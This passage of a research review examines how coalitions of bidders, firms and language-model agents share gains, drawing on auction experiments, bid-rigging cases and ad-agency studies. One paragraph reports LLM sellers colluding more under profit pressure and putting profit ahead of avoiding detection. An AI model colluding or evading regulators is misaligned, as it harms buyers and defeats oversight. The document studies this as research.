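Using all eight agents cost 0.40 and added a duplication penalty of 0.16, which together cancelled about two-thirds of the quality they produced. The simple procedure did much worse when certain pairs of agents were especially valuable together, achieving as little as 66% of the best possible utility. It evaluates one agent at a time, so it can miss two agents that are worth using only as a pair. Errors in estimating each agent's contribution also lowered its score, to 79% in the noisiest case.

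Eslami proposes using Shapley values to choose agents and price their work, but the simulation doesn't pay out these values. It calculates them for one task, to check that a quick estimate is close to the exact figure, and it is. The values divide what all eight agents would earn together. A system that used only two agents would have to calculate new shares for that pair and decide whether the other six should get anything. Eslami leaves tests with real language models for later work.

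### Leaving, payments and reactions

None of these simulations lets a member leave. The ad and electricity studies compare members' results with their baselines rather than with what they could get by leaving. González-Rueda and colleagues calculate what each group could earn separately, but the households never act on that figure. Romano and colleagues design their agency's charges to guarantee each client a minimum payoff, but the simulated ad coalitions have no charges.

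Only the household study divides money among the members, although such payments could make a large difference when members are unequal. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) shows this with pairs of programs that each set one firm's output and learn by trial and error, with no agreement between them. It measures both total profits and each firm's share, averaged over 1,000 runs per setting.

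When the two firms had the same costs, they would have earned a total of 1,152 under competition and could have earned at most 1,296. The programs learned to hold back output and earned about 1,275. In the most unequal case, one firm's cost was 1 per unit and the other's was 37. Under competition, they would have earned 1,764 and 36, a total of 1,800, and the programs earned about that much. The firms could have earned 2,025 if the higher-cost firm had shut down, but it had no reason to do so without compensation. If the other firm had paid it between 36 and 261, both would have earned at least as much as under competition.

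These programs also react to each other. When Martin and colleagues removed the programs' memory of the previous round, profits fell to about the competitive level. The ad simulations by Guan and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues draw outside bids from a distribution that never changes, so the outsiders do not react. Both papers leave adaptive outsiders to future work.

The coalition's gains could shrink if outside bidders adapt. If a coalition wins more ads, outsiders with fixed budgets have money left over, and their pacing programs would raise their bids. In the uniform example with four members, the coalition eventually wins every auction and pays the outside bid each time. If the average outside bid rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the coalition kept winning, its total utility would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 per auction.

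## What experiments with people and language models show

Participants in experiments can refuse to join a coalition, hold out for more money or break an agreement, which members in most simulations cannot do. Some are students bidding in laboratory auctions, and others are language models.

### Bidders who paid each other

In *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions*, Noussair and Seres (2017) ran second-price auctions with 166 students at Tilburg University. In each auction, two students bid against each other and a weak computerized bidder. For 126 of the students, the pair could form a ring (a coalition of bidders) if both agreed.

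The two members of a ring could chat before holding a knockout, in which each named an amount. The one who named more became the ring's only bidder and paid the other the lower amount. The software enforced the payment and kept the other student out of the auction, so neither could leave the ring after seeing the split.

Students chose to join 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, although theory predicted that every student would join. Students with higher values were less willing.

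In one version, students knew exactly what an item was worth to them. In another, part of its value was the same for both, and each had only a rough clue to that part. The table shows who gained how much, as a percentage of the most the auctions could have produced. The computerized bidder got the small remainder.

| | Both students | Seller | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known values, no ring | 30.6% | 63.7% | 5.5% |
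| Known values, ring | 50.1% | 33.9% | 13.8% |
| Uncertain values, rings banned | 25.2% | 69.5% | 5.1% |
| Uncertain values, rings permitted but not formed | 42.0% | 51.0% | 7.0% |
| Uncertain values, ring | 60.0% | 26.4% | 11.7% |

Students in rings earned more in total, but more value was lost because the item more often went to someone who valued it less. Noussair and Seres had expected rings to reduce this loss when values were uncertain, since members could pool their clues. But students often misled each other in the chat, and the private values they reported were almost unrelated to their real ones. Their knockout bids also rose less with their values than theory predicts, so the wrong bidder sometimes won the knockout.

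Students chose whether to form a ring, so most rows of the table compare different kinds of students. A fairer comparison is between the sessions that permitted rings and those that banned them. Permitting rings raised a student's earnings by about 120 coins, or €1.20, per auction.

The members did not share the gain as theory predicted. When students knew their values, the ring's bidder earned an average of 119 coins, compared with a predicted 288, and the student who stood aside earned 204, compared with a predicted 130. The loser of this knockout receives the amount they named, so anyone who expects to lose is tempted to name a high figure.

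As a result, the ring's bidder kept only about 18% of the possible surplus, while students who won without a ring kept about 31%. The pair's total was much higher with a ring, but the student who won the item probably did worse. Noussair and Seres suggest this is why students with high values were less willing to join.

### Agreements without payments

In the main experiment of *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren, 2019), 144 students bid in groups of three for at least 35 rounds and knew one another's values. In each round, the software announced an agreement that only the member with the highest value would bid. The other two could not be paid for staying out, and they could break the agreement by bidding anyway.

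In theory, breaking the agreement should be profitable in a first-price auction but not in an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder remains. Suppose the two highest values are 60 and 40. In a first-price auction, the chosen bidder would like to bid 0, but then the other member could bid 1 and earn 39. In an English auction, the chosen bidder can stay in until the price passes 40, so the other member gains nothing by entering.

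| | First-price | English |
|---|---|---|
| Members who bid when they had agreed not to | 69% | 45% |
| Groups in which at least one member did so | 92% | 68% |
| Auctions won by the chosen bidder | 78% | 93% |
| Average price, as a share of the second-highest value | 98% | 58% |

The agreement held more often in English auctions, as theory predicts. The member with the second-highest value, who had more to gain from bidding, was more likely to break it than the member with the lowest. But students did not follow theory closely in either auction. In first-price auctions, 31% of those who had agreed to stay out did so, although they could have expected a profit from bidding. Hinloopen and colleagues suggest that some students like to keep promises. In English auctions, 45% entered, although it rarely earned them anything.

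In a second experiment, 54 students stayed in the same groups throughout. Both members who were supposed to stay out did so in 55% of English auctions, compared with 32% in the main experiment. The difference was not statistically significant, and each type of auction had only nine groups.

Payments seem to make agreements to bid low much easier to keep. Hinloopen and colleagues describe an experiment by Agranov and Yariv in which bidders could talk before the auction. Talking alone lowered bids only a little. When bidders could also send each other money afterward, very low prices became common, although nothing forced anyone to pay. A coalition may therefore be able to compensate its members without a binding contract, at least for small sums.

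### Contracts and mediators for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games where each player does better by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. They told each model to maximize its own points.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

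Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to encourage cooperation, two of which resemble an agency's options:

- **Contracts** let players pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2. A lone defector then ends up with 1 and the other player with 2, so cooperating always earns more.
- **Mediators** can choose on a player's behalf but cannot move points between players. Suppose a mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both hand over their choice, and otherwise to defect for whichever one did. A player then never loses by handing over its choice.

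The models proposed contracts or mediators and voted on them. Each model could then reject the winning contract or decline to use the mediator, so it could opt out after seeing the terms but not after seeing the result.

In the table, 0 is what a player gets when everyone defects and 1 is what it gets when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Model | Neither | Mediator | Contract |
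|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Every model did better with a mediator or a contract than with neither. On average, models earned more with contracts than with mediators, but Claude earned much less. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts. Claude's results varied widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Both versions of Gemini earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, which means they gained at the expense of other models.

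GPT-4o did worst, partly because it often declined to use the mediator. Sometimes it worked out that handing its choice to the mediator was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable." Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones, and the average rose to almost 1 with either contracts or mediators.

A mediator can also raise the total by limiting which agents people may use, but this may hurt one side. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, make a theoretical case for such mediators and give an example of two parties whose AI agents bargain over a contract. Banning a tool that looks up market prices raises their total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. Each party gets 3.90 without the ban; with it, one gets 4.62 and the other 3.85. If the party that gains paid the other between 0.05 and 0.72, neither would be worse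 off than before the ban. They suggest that designers could require a mediator to make nobody worse off.

### Negotiating after the work is done

In the contract experiment, models agreed on payments before they acted. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiate both before and after a task. Before acting, an agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others and asks for or offers a payment. Afterward, the agents estimate what each contributed and bargain over the reward.

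The simplest task is an escape room. One agent must pull a lever, at a cost of 1, so that the other can leave and earn 10. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent that leaves should pay the other 5.5. Hua and colleagues compared four setups, all using the model DeepSeek-V3:

- Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed.
- Agents that negotiated without further guidance succeeded occasionally.
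- Agents that also reasoned about payments beforehand cooperated, but whichever reached an agreement first often got too much.
- Agents that used the full method cooperated and split the gain almost equally.

In a harder game, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks. If the team wins, it also earns a shared reward, which is larger if it wins quickly and more heroes survive. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes rarely protected one another, and their combined damage fell short of the monster's health in all nine battles listed. With the full method, their damage was enough in eight of nine.

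The full method also brought the agreed shares within 3 percentage points of the fair shares Hua and colleagues calculated. Without the final round of bargaining, the gap reached 6 points. At the easiest level, the fair share for the hero that most often drew the monster's attacks was 29.5% of the reward. That hero got 25% without the final bargaining and 30% with it. Hua and colleagues list these shares rather than the points each hero received, so the results do not show that every hero gained.

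The formula that agents apply after a task counts only what an agent adds to the full team, while the Shapley value also counts what it adds to each smaller group. In the escape room, the formula would credit each agent with the entire 9, since neither can earn anything without the other. The agents then have to bargain their claims down to what is available.

Similar claims came up when six agents acted as the staff of a software company and divided the reward for building a painting app. The programmer asked for 40% on the grounds that "Without me, no app exists," and settled for 35%. The chief executive asked for 20% and got 5%. On another project, the technology chief and the programmer each got 25%, although the technology chief's recorded work justified only 5% to 12% and the programmer's justified 31% to 47%.

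An agent in these negotiations can reject an offer and propose another, but it cannot leave after seeing its share. By then it has already done the work, so leaving would not recover what it contributed.

### Agents free to change teams

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents form teams to answer questions involving math, facts and logic. Two agents were based on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3. One agent could switch teams in each round, for up to 30 rounds. Members of a team split its value equally and could not pay one another.

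Guo and colleagues count a set of teams as stable if no single agent would rather join another team or work alone. To test stability, they asked each agent about every alternative three times and took the majority answer. They ran 2,400 trials, 400 for each of six methods. In their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, they tell an agent to compare the teams' skills, likely performance and coordination costs before it chooses.

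| Method | Stable | Same preference when asked again | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

Under Guo and colleagues' payoff formula, however, every agent should have worked alone. A team's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. One GPT-4 agent has average skills of 0.723, so it earns 0.573 alone after subtracting the cost of 0.150. If it joins the other GPT-4 agent, their best scores average 0.733 and the coordination cost is 0.369, so each earns half of the remainder, or 0.182. Every agent could earn at least 0.51 alone but less than 0.20 in a team of any size.

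Yet in one trial that ended with stable teams, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others because its math skills complemented theirs. This cut its payoff under the formula from 0.57 to 0.04. The agents had to estimate payoffs themselves, and the test for stability relied on the preferences they stated. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that consistently prefers a worse team still makes the outcome more stable. The 73.2% therefore measures how often agents were content to stay, even though staying may not always have been in their interest.

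*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) also finds that teams can earn less than their members would separately. It tests six pairs of different models on 32 tasks. On most tasks, each pair's joint score was lower than the sum of the two models' separate scores. With two agents, the Shapley value gives each its separate score plus half the difference between the joint score and that sum, so both get less than they would alone when the joint score is lower than the sum.

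But adding separate scores can make working alone look better than it is. If the highest possible score is 1, two agents that each score 0.6 alone can never match their total of 1.2 by working together. The sum is a fair baseline only if someone would pay for both answers. Guo and colleagues' formula has the same problem, because it counts a separate reward for each agent that answers the same question.

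### From small games to markets

When recent language models knew the payoffs, they mostly acted as theory predicts for selfish players. Without a contract or mediator, they defected in almost every game. By contrast, nearly a third of the students in first-price auctions kept an agreement they could have profited from breaking, though the comparison is loose because the models had no agreement to keep. GPT-4o, the oldest model Tewolde and colleagues tested, cooperated about half the time in most games.

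When agents had to estimate the payoffs, at least some stayed in teams that, in theory, they should have left. An agency's client also has to estimate its baseline and its outside option, and an agent acting for the client could get either wrong.

Laboratory auctions also leave out much of how the rest of the market would react to collusion. In Noussair and Seres' auctions, the computerized bidder drew its bids from the same range whether or not the students colluded, and no seller responded with the higher reserve price recommended in Graham and Marshall's theory. The students in the two auction experiments earned about €14 and €12 on average, in sessions of less than two hours. Their choices are weak evidence of whether firms would keep an agreement for years or risk prosecution for it.

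Instructions can also change how agents behave. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acted as buyers and sellers, and both sides could make offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight. When an authority figure pressed them for more profit, they colluded sooner and more strongly, and tended to put profit ahead of avoiding detection. An agency that pushes its agents for higher returns might similarly encourage collusion without asking for it.

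Differences between members may make cooperation harder. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models how language-model agents weigh their own payoffs against those of others. Similar agents tend toward choices that maximize their total payoff, but very unequal agents do not reach that outcome. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested also had trouble writing contracts for the one game in which the players had different roles. For most models, only 50% to 67% of proposals made cooperation a sound choice for both players. An ad agency's clients usually have different budgets and values, so experiments with identical players may make agreement look easier than it would be for those clients.

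## What records of real bidding groups show

Students in a laboratory auction stay together for an hour or two, but some groups of real firms have coordinated their bids for more than ten years. Few of these groups left records of what members paid one another, because most had to hide the payments from prosecutors. The best surviving evidence is about stamp dealers in New York and milk suppliers in Florida and Texas. Research on advertising agencies covers far more auctions but shows much less about who kept the gains.

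### A ring of stamp dealers

A ring of wholesale stamp dealers rigged auctions, mainly in New York, from about 1980 until 1997, and had 11 members by the end. In *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker (2010) analyzed more than 1,700 of the knockout auctions in which the members decided who would get each lot. The records cover about a year and come from faxes and notes kept by one member, who was well known in the ring for worrying that the others would underpay him.

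Before each public auction, members sent their bids to a New York taxi driver who worked for the ring. The driver found the highest bid on each lot and then bid up to that amount in the public auction, or hired someone else to do it. If the ring won, its highest bidder got the stamps and paid the other members who had sent the driver bids above the public price. Members settled these debts every quarter.

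On June 24, 1997, the ring bought Lot 49 at Sotheby's for $6,750. Four members had bid for it in the knockout, offering $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100. The lowest bidder got nothing, because that bid was below the public price. The ring divided the rest in two steps:

- The gap between $6,750 and $7,500 was $750. The winner kept half, and the members who had bid $8,000 and $7,500 got $187.50 each.
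- The gap between $7,500 and $8,000 was $500. The winner kept half, and the member who had bid $8,000 got the other $250.

The winner therefore paid $625 in total, of which one member received $437.50 and another $187.50.

Until the late 1980s, the ring split each step equally among the winner and the eligible losers. The table shows what each member would have earned on Lot 49 if the knockout bids had equaled the members' true values.

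| Knockout bid | No ring | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,625.00 |
| $8,000 | 0 | $500 | $437.50 |
| $7,500 | 0 | $250 | $187.50 |
| $5,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $1,000 | $2,250 | $2,250.00 |

The earlier rule gives each member its Shapley value when members bid honestly. The later rule moves money from the losers to the winner whenever at least three members bid above the public price. No member does worse under either rule than it would without the ring.

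Book dealers used a similar method in 1919, when such rings were still legal in Britain. At the sale of the Ruxley Lodge library, 81 London booksellers bought books for £3,161 and then held at least four knockout rounds among themselves, which raised another £10,292. The participants in each round shared its proceeds equally, and only the more successful dealers went on to the next, so the last round had eight participants.

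### Members who joined for the payments

The stamp dealers bid more than they thought lots were worth in the knockout because higher losing bids brought larger payments. Asker estimates that a typical strong member who valued a lot at $800 bid $877.

The payments also attracted dealers who had little interest in the stamps. One of them, whom Asker calls D, testified that the aim was to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps." D bid in 715 knockouts. When at least one other member also bid, D made the highest bid only 10% of the time but received a payment 20% of the time, about as often as most other members. Over the year, D collected $22,251 more than he paid out. Another weak bidder, G, collected nearly as much from only 186 knockouts.

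At the other extreme, member E paid out $74,418 more than he received. He may still have gained from belonging to the ring, because he was also buying valuable stamps at reduced prices. His largest payment was $15,500, on a lot that cost $26,000 in the public auction.

Asker estimated the gains by using a model of the knockout to infer members' values from their bids. The estimates cover only lots on which exactly two members bid. The ring gained an average of about $26 on each of these lots it won, with a 90% confidence interval of $16 to $74. The three weakest members together received about $22 of this, and the eight stronger ones received less than $5.

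The stronger members therefore gained only slightly on average, and some may have lost. One dealer left the ring in the late 1980s because he thought its prices were so inflated that a winner would overpay.

A ring that could choose its bids perfectly would have gained about $37 per lot, so this one captured 72% of the possible gain. It lost the rest by overbidding. In 19% of its wins, it paid more than the lot was worth to it.

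### Why the ring lasted

The ring expelled at least two members in its early years, one for not paying his debts and the other because members believed he cared only about collecting payments. D had the same motive but stayed in the ring.

Asker suggests that the stronger dealers may have tolerated weak members because an expelled member could report the ring to the authorities in return for immunity. This would have given a weak member a claim on the proceeds unrelated to its contribution to the ring's gains. The dealer who eventually alerted the authorities had never been in the ring.

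The ring's aggressive bidding may also have discouraged members from leaving, since a dealer who left would have had to compete against it. To keep its bids high, the ring required its agent to go all the way up to the winning knockout bid.

Suppose the winner valued a lot at $800 and the second-highest knockout bid was $850. The winner owed the other member half the difference between $850 and the public price. At a price of $750, the winner would gain $50 on the lot and owe $50, so a winner who controlled the bidding would stop at $750. The ring would then lose some lots that were worth more to it than they sold for, and members would be tempted to bid for these secretly. The winner couldn't stop early because the agent did the bidding.

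Members also seem to have held back from seeking payments from one another. No more than eight of the 11 ever bid on the same lot, although any member could have entered a low bid on every lot in the hope of a payment. Asker thinks they may have feared punishment or a bad reputation, but the time it took to prepare bids could also explain the pattern.

### Who paid for the ring's gains

Some or all of a rise in the members' total utility may be a loss to sellers or rival bidders, which that total does not count. On the lots that Asker modeled, sellers lost an average of $27 to $37 each time the ring won. The range reflects uncertainty about how high other bidders would have gone. The ring lowered the price in 27% of these wins, by an average of 17%.

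Overbidding sometimes helped the seller at other bidders' expense. Suppose the strongest member values a lot at $800 but bids $877 in the knockout, and the other members value it at much less. If the only serious outsider values the lot at $850, the ring buys it for $850. Without the ring, the outsider would have won it for $800. The outsider therefore misses a $50 gain, the member loses $50, and the seller receives $50 more. If the outsider instead values the lot at $900, the outsider still wins but pays $877 instead of $800.

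Outsiders lost about $10 for each lot the ring won, because the ring sometimes outbid someone who valued the lot more. Asker estimates that higher prices cost them roughly another $20 per lot, but this figure is much less certain because the records don't include losing bids in the public auctions. Together, these losses are about as large as the sellers'. Even so, Asker knew of no case in which outside bidders had sued a ring for damages.

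### Milk suppliers with and without payments

In the 1980s, groups of dairies in Florida and Texas rigged bids to supply milk to schools. All the accused firms pleaded guilty, and they paid about $15 million in fines in Florida and $8 million in Texas. Pesendorfer compared how the two groups divided their contracts.

An indictment in Florida states that members compensated another firm for submitting rigged bids. Pesendorfer found no evidence of payments in Texas, and the pattern of contracts there suggests that members did not make any.

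| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Legal evidence of payments | Yes | None found |
| Contracts won by the previous year's supplier | 41% | 79% |
| Firm 1's yearly share of revenue | 5% to 38% | 11% to 15% |
| Firm 5 in Texas, firm 2 in Florida | 4% to 35% | 8% to 17% |

Members' shares of contracts varied nearly three times as much in Florida as in Texas, and their shares of revenue nearly six times as much. Florida's members won again 35% of the contracts they had held the year before, compared with 70% for firms outside the group.

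A lack of nearby rivals, which Pesendorfer considered as an explanation, does not seem to account for the dairies' stable shares in Texas. An average of almost six firms bid in each county, and about four of them won at least one contract there during the period.

A group whose members can pay each other can give every contract to its cheapest supplier. Without payments, the group must give each member enough contracts to keep it from leaving, even in a year when that member's costs are high. Pesendorfer proves that, when there are many contracts, the number each member wins varies more under the most efficient arrangement with payments than under one that ranks contracts without payments. For a group of seven similar firms, the variance is at least 1.86 times as large.

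Dairies can keep fixed shares even as the schools each one supplies change. In 1985, one Texas member gained four contracts and lost three, while another gained one and lost one. When a member lost a contract, another member won it 72% of the time.

Such swaps can replace some payments. If two dairies each hold a contract that the other could supply for $1,000 less, both gain by trading contracts, and neither has to pay the other. But if one dairy can supply both contracts for less, it can take over the other dairy's contract only by paying for it or giving up something else.

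School boards made these arrangements easier to enforce by announcing every bidder's name and price. They also awarded contracts on different dates between April and July, so members could punish a cheater within the same year. An agency coalition without payments could similarly give each client a steady share of ads and let clients trade places when their needs changed. Such trades would work best for clients that want different ads.

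The contract records don't include the dairies' costs or their profits without collusion, so they can't show whether every member gained. The Texas group's stability suggests that its members were satisfied with their shares, but they may also have stayed because leaving would have set off a price war.

### When outsiders gain

Firms outside the Texas group could benefit from its higher prices. Caoui (2021), in *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging*, compared bids in the Dallas–Fort Worth area with bids in Waco and San Antonio, where investigators had found no collusion. The largest dairy outside the group bid significantly higher when it faced the group.

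Schools therefore overpaid even when they bought from this dairy. Caoui estimates that the overpayment on a contract with it was at least 35% of the overpayment on a contract with a group member. The two overpayments could be about equal if the group chose its bidder at random instead of picking its cheapest supplier.

Outsiders fared better in the milk auctions than in the stamp auctions partly because of the auction rules. A milk supplier received the price it bid, so an outsider that expected weaker competition could ask for more. An outside stamp dealer's best strategy was to bid up to the lot's value, whatever the ring did. The ring also often bid too high.

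Some of the extra money schools paid for milk covered higher supply costs instead of adding to dairies' profits. The group sometimes bid so high that it lost a contract to a supplier with higher costs. Caoui estimates that this raised the winning supplier's cost by an average of 5.9%, or $2,337 per contract.

### How agencies differ from illegal rings

The stamp and milk groups were illegal and hidden, so their records are limited evidence about automated coalitions. Investigators obtained records only from groups they caught, which may have been unusually long-lived or careless. Members also couldn't ask a court to enforce their agreements, and each payment created evidence against them.

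An advertising agency can openly sign contracts, keep accounts and credit money to clients. It can also drop a client without fear of being reported as an illegal ring. Compensation should therefore be easier for an agency than for a group of milk suppliers, although an agency has less reason to share its gains if clients can't see them.

Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019) write in *From Mad Men to Maths Men* that an agency generally doesn't break US or European antitrust law by coordinating its clients' bids, because it is an independent company acting for its own profit. The arrangement could be illegal if competing advertisers agreed to hire the same agency to coordinate prices.

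### Agency mergers and Google's revenue

Decarolis and Rovigatti studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions, using data on about 6,000 large US advertisers and their agencies. Between 2014 and 2017, the seven US agency networks made 21 acquisitions and sold two agencies, which changed how many competing advertisers shared a network.

The researchers first grouped keywords into markets by meaning and by which advertisers bid on them, so that "car" and "automobile" could belong to the same market. An average market had 37 keywords and four advertisers. They measured concentration in each market by squaring each network's or independent agency's percentage share of clicks and adding the results. If two networks with shares of 10% and 12% merge, this index rises by 2 × 10 × 12 = 240 points.

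Comparing concentrated markets with others could be misleading. If a product suddenly became popular, for instance, Google's revenue would rise and more advertisers might hire the same specialist agency. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used the rise in concentration that each merger would have caused if the agencies had kept their earlier shares. Large mergers affect many markets at once, so changes in any one market are unlikely to have caused them. For example, the network WPP bought one agency with clients in 1,049 markets.

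The average merger-related increase, 245 points, reduced Google's revenue in a market by an estimated 11.3%. The standard error implies a range of about 5% to 17%. The estimate covers the short run, before Google had much time to respond.

Most of the acquired agencies' clients appear to have stayed, even if they now shared a network with competitors. The index rose by about 0.83 points for each point it would have risen if every client had stayed. Clients may have stayed because they benefited, because switching was costly or because they didn't notice the change.

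### How agencies reduce competition

Keeping clients from advertising on searches for one another's brands can lower prices. The American Economic Association's *The rise of advertising giants in the attention economy* (2021) gives the example of Marriott and Sheraton, which might both save money if each bid only on searches for its own name. Decarolis and Rovigatti found that, after a merger, advertisers became less likely to bid on competitors' names but no less likely to bid on their own.

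Such an arrangement can raise the clients' total profit without helping each of them. A little-known hotel may get many of its customers by advertising on searches for a famous competitor, while the famous hotel gets few from searches for the little-known one. If both stop bidding on those searches, the famous hotel may save money while the other loses most of its visitors. Lower prices alone aren't enough to tell whether a client was harmed in this way.

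Agencies can also divide a single keyword between clients. Google lets advertisers choose areas as small as a zip code and times as short as 15 minutes, so software can make two clients take turns without bidding against each other. Over time, both could reach similar audiences at lower prices, much as they would under bid rotation.

In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2023), Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues looked for coordination in individual bids. They used a search engine's internal records for 71 popular keywords from 2010 and 2011, each with one agency bidding for exactly two advertisers. For each keyword, they compared repeated auctions with the predictions of competition and coordination models, and found that coordination fit better in 55% of cases.

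Decarolis and colleagues then estimated what the bidders would have paid under competition. When an agency holds down a client's bid, researchers can infer only a range for the client's true value. They used the top of that range, so their results are upper limits. Coordination cost the search engine at most 5.3% to 10.4% of the revenue it would have earned under competition.

About three-quarters of the search engine's loss came from independent advertisers lowering their bids when the agency's clients competed less. A lower bid from an independent advertiser can save money for the advertiser ranked just above it, whether or not that advertiser is in the coalition, so the search engine's loss does not equal the coalition's gain.

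Google may also respond in ways that hurt advertisers outside the coalition. In May 2017 it raised minimum prices for some keywords, which in theory a seller facing a coalition should do, and it has also reduced the number of ad positions. Decarolis and Rovigatti warn that higher minimums could exclude small advertisers that are not coordinating.

### Shared software in other markets

Companies can also end up coordinating prices or bids because they buy software from the same supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines this in the Australian electricity market, where outside companies provide bidding software for large batteries. The study matches each battery to its software provider and combines this with bids and prices recorded every five minutes. The bidding patterns are consistent with software that responds to market conditions, but the patterns alone can't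 rule out coordination.

Rental housing provides more direct evidence. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* cites Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), who found that a shared pricing algorithm takes competing landlords' profits into account. Such an algorithm could still leave an individual landlord worse off.

### Who keeps the savings

The search-advertising data do not show how agencies and clients divided the savings, because they include click prices but not agencies' contracts or clients' profits. Decarolis and Rovigatti write that clients' benefits depend on how strongly agencies compete, and that they know of "no conclusive evidence" on this.

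For the same rise in concentration that went with an 11.3% fall in Google's revenue, the estimates imply that the average price clients paid per click fell by about 3%. Changes in the number of keywords and searches were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A small increase in fees could cancel a saving of that size. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite fees of about 17% of ad spending, though that figure comes from display advertising rather than search. At that rate, a client that spends $100 on ads pays $117 in total. If prices fall by 3%, the same clicks cost $97 and the fee is $16.49, so the client saves $3.51. But if the agency raises its fee to 20.6%, the client again pays $117, and the agency keeps the entire saving.

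A percentage fee also gives the agency a reason to want high spending. In this example, its income falls by 51 cents if it lowers prices without changing its rate. It can make up for this if clients spend the savings on more ads or if lower prices attract new clients. It could also collect money from media owners without clients knowing.

Richard Foster, a former WPP executive, sued the company in November 2025 over discounts that its media business obtained by pooling clients' spending. According to Campaign Asia's *Rebates back in spotlight*, the suit claims that the business kept these discounts on a large scale as a "non-disclosed profit centre" instead of passing them on. The claims mainly concern deals with television and other media companies, not bids in search auctions.

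Foster estimates that such deals brought in $3 billion to $4 billion between 2019 and 2024, of which WPP kept up to $2 billion. Storyboard18 reports that the suit includes no documents that directly support these figures. It adds that keeping rebates isn't necessarily illegal but could breach agreements with clients. WPP denies the allegations and said the court had made no findings, according to BestMediaInfo's *Former WPP exec files $100 million lawsuit over alleged kickbacks, improper rebates*.

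The suit also raises the question of which clients benefit from pooled spending. According to BestMediaInfo, an agency can combine clients' budgets to reach the spending levels at which media owners offer cash rebates or cheaper ad space. Google was WPP's largest US client, with $2.3 billion a year in billings, but reportedly used less than 1% of the ad space that its spending helped the agency obtain. A large client might therefore contribute heavily to a group discount but get little of it, unless its contract entitles it to a share of the rebates and lets it check the agency's accounts.
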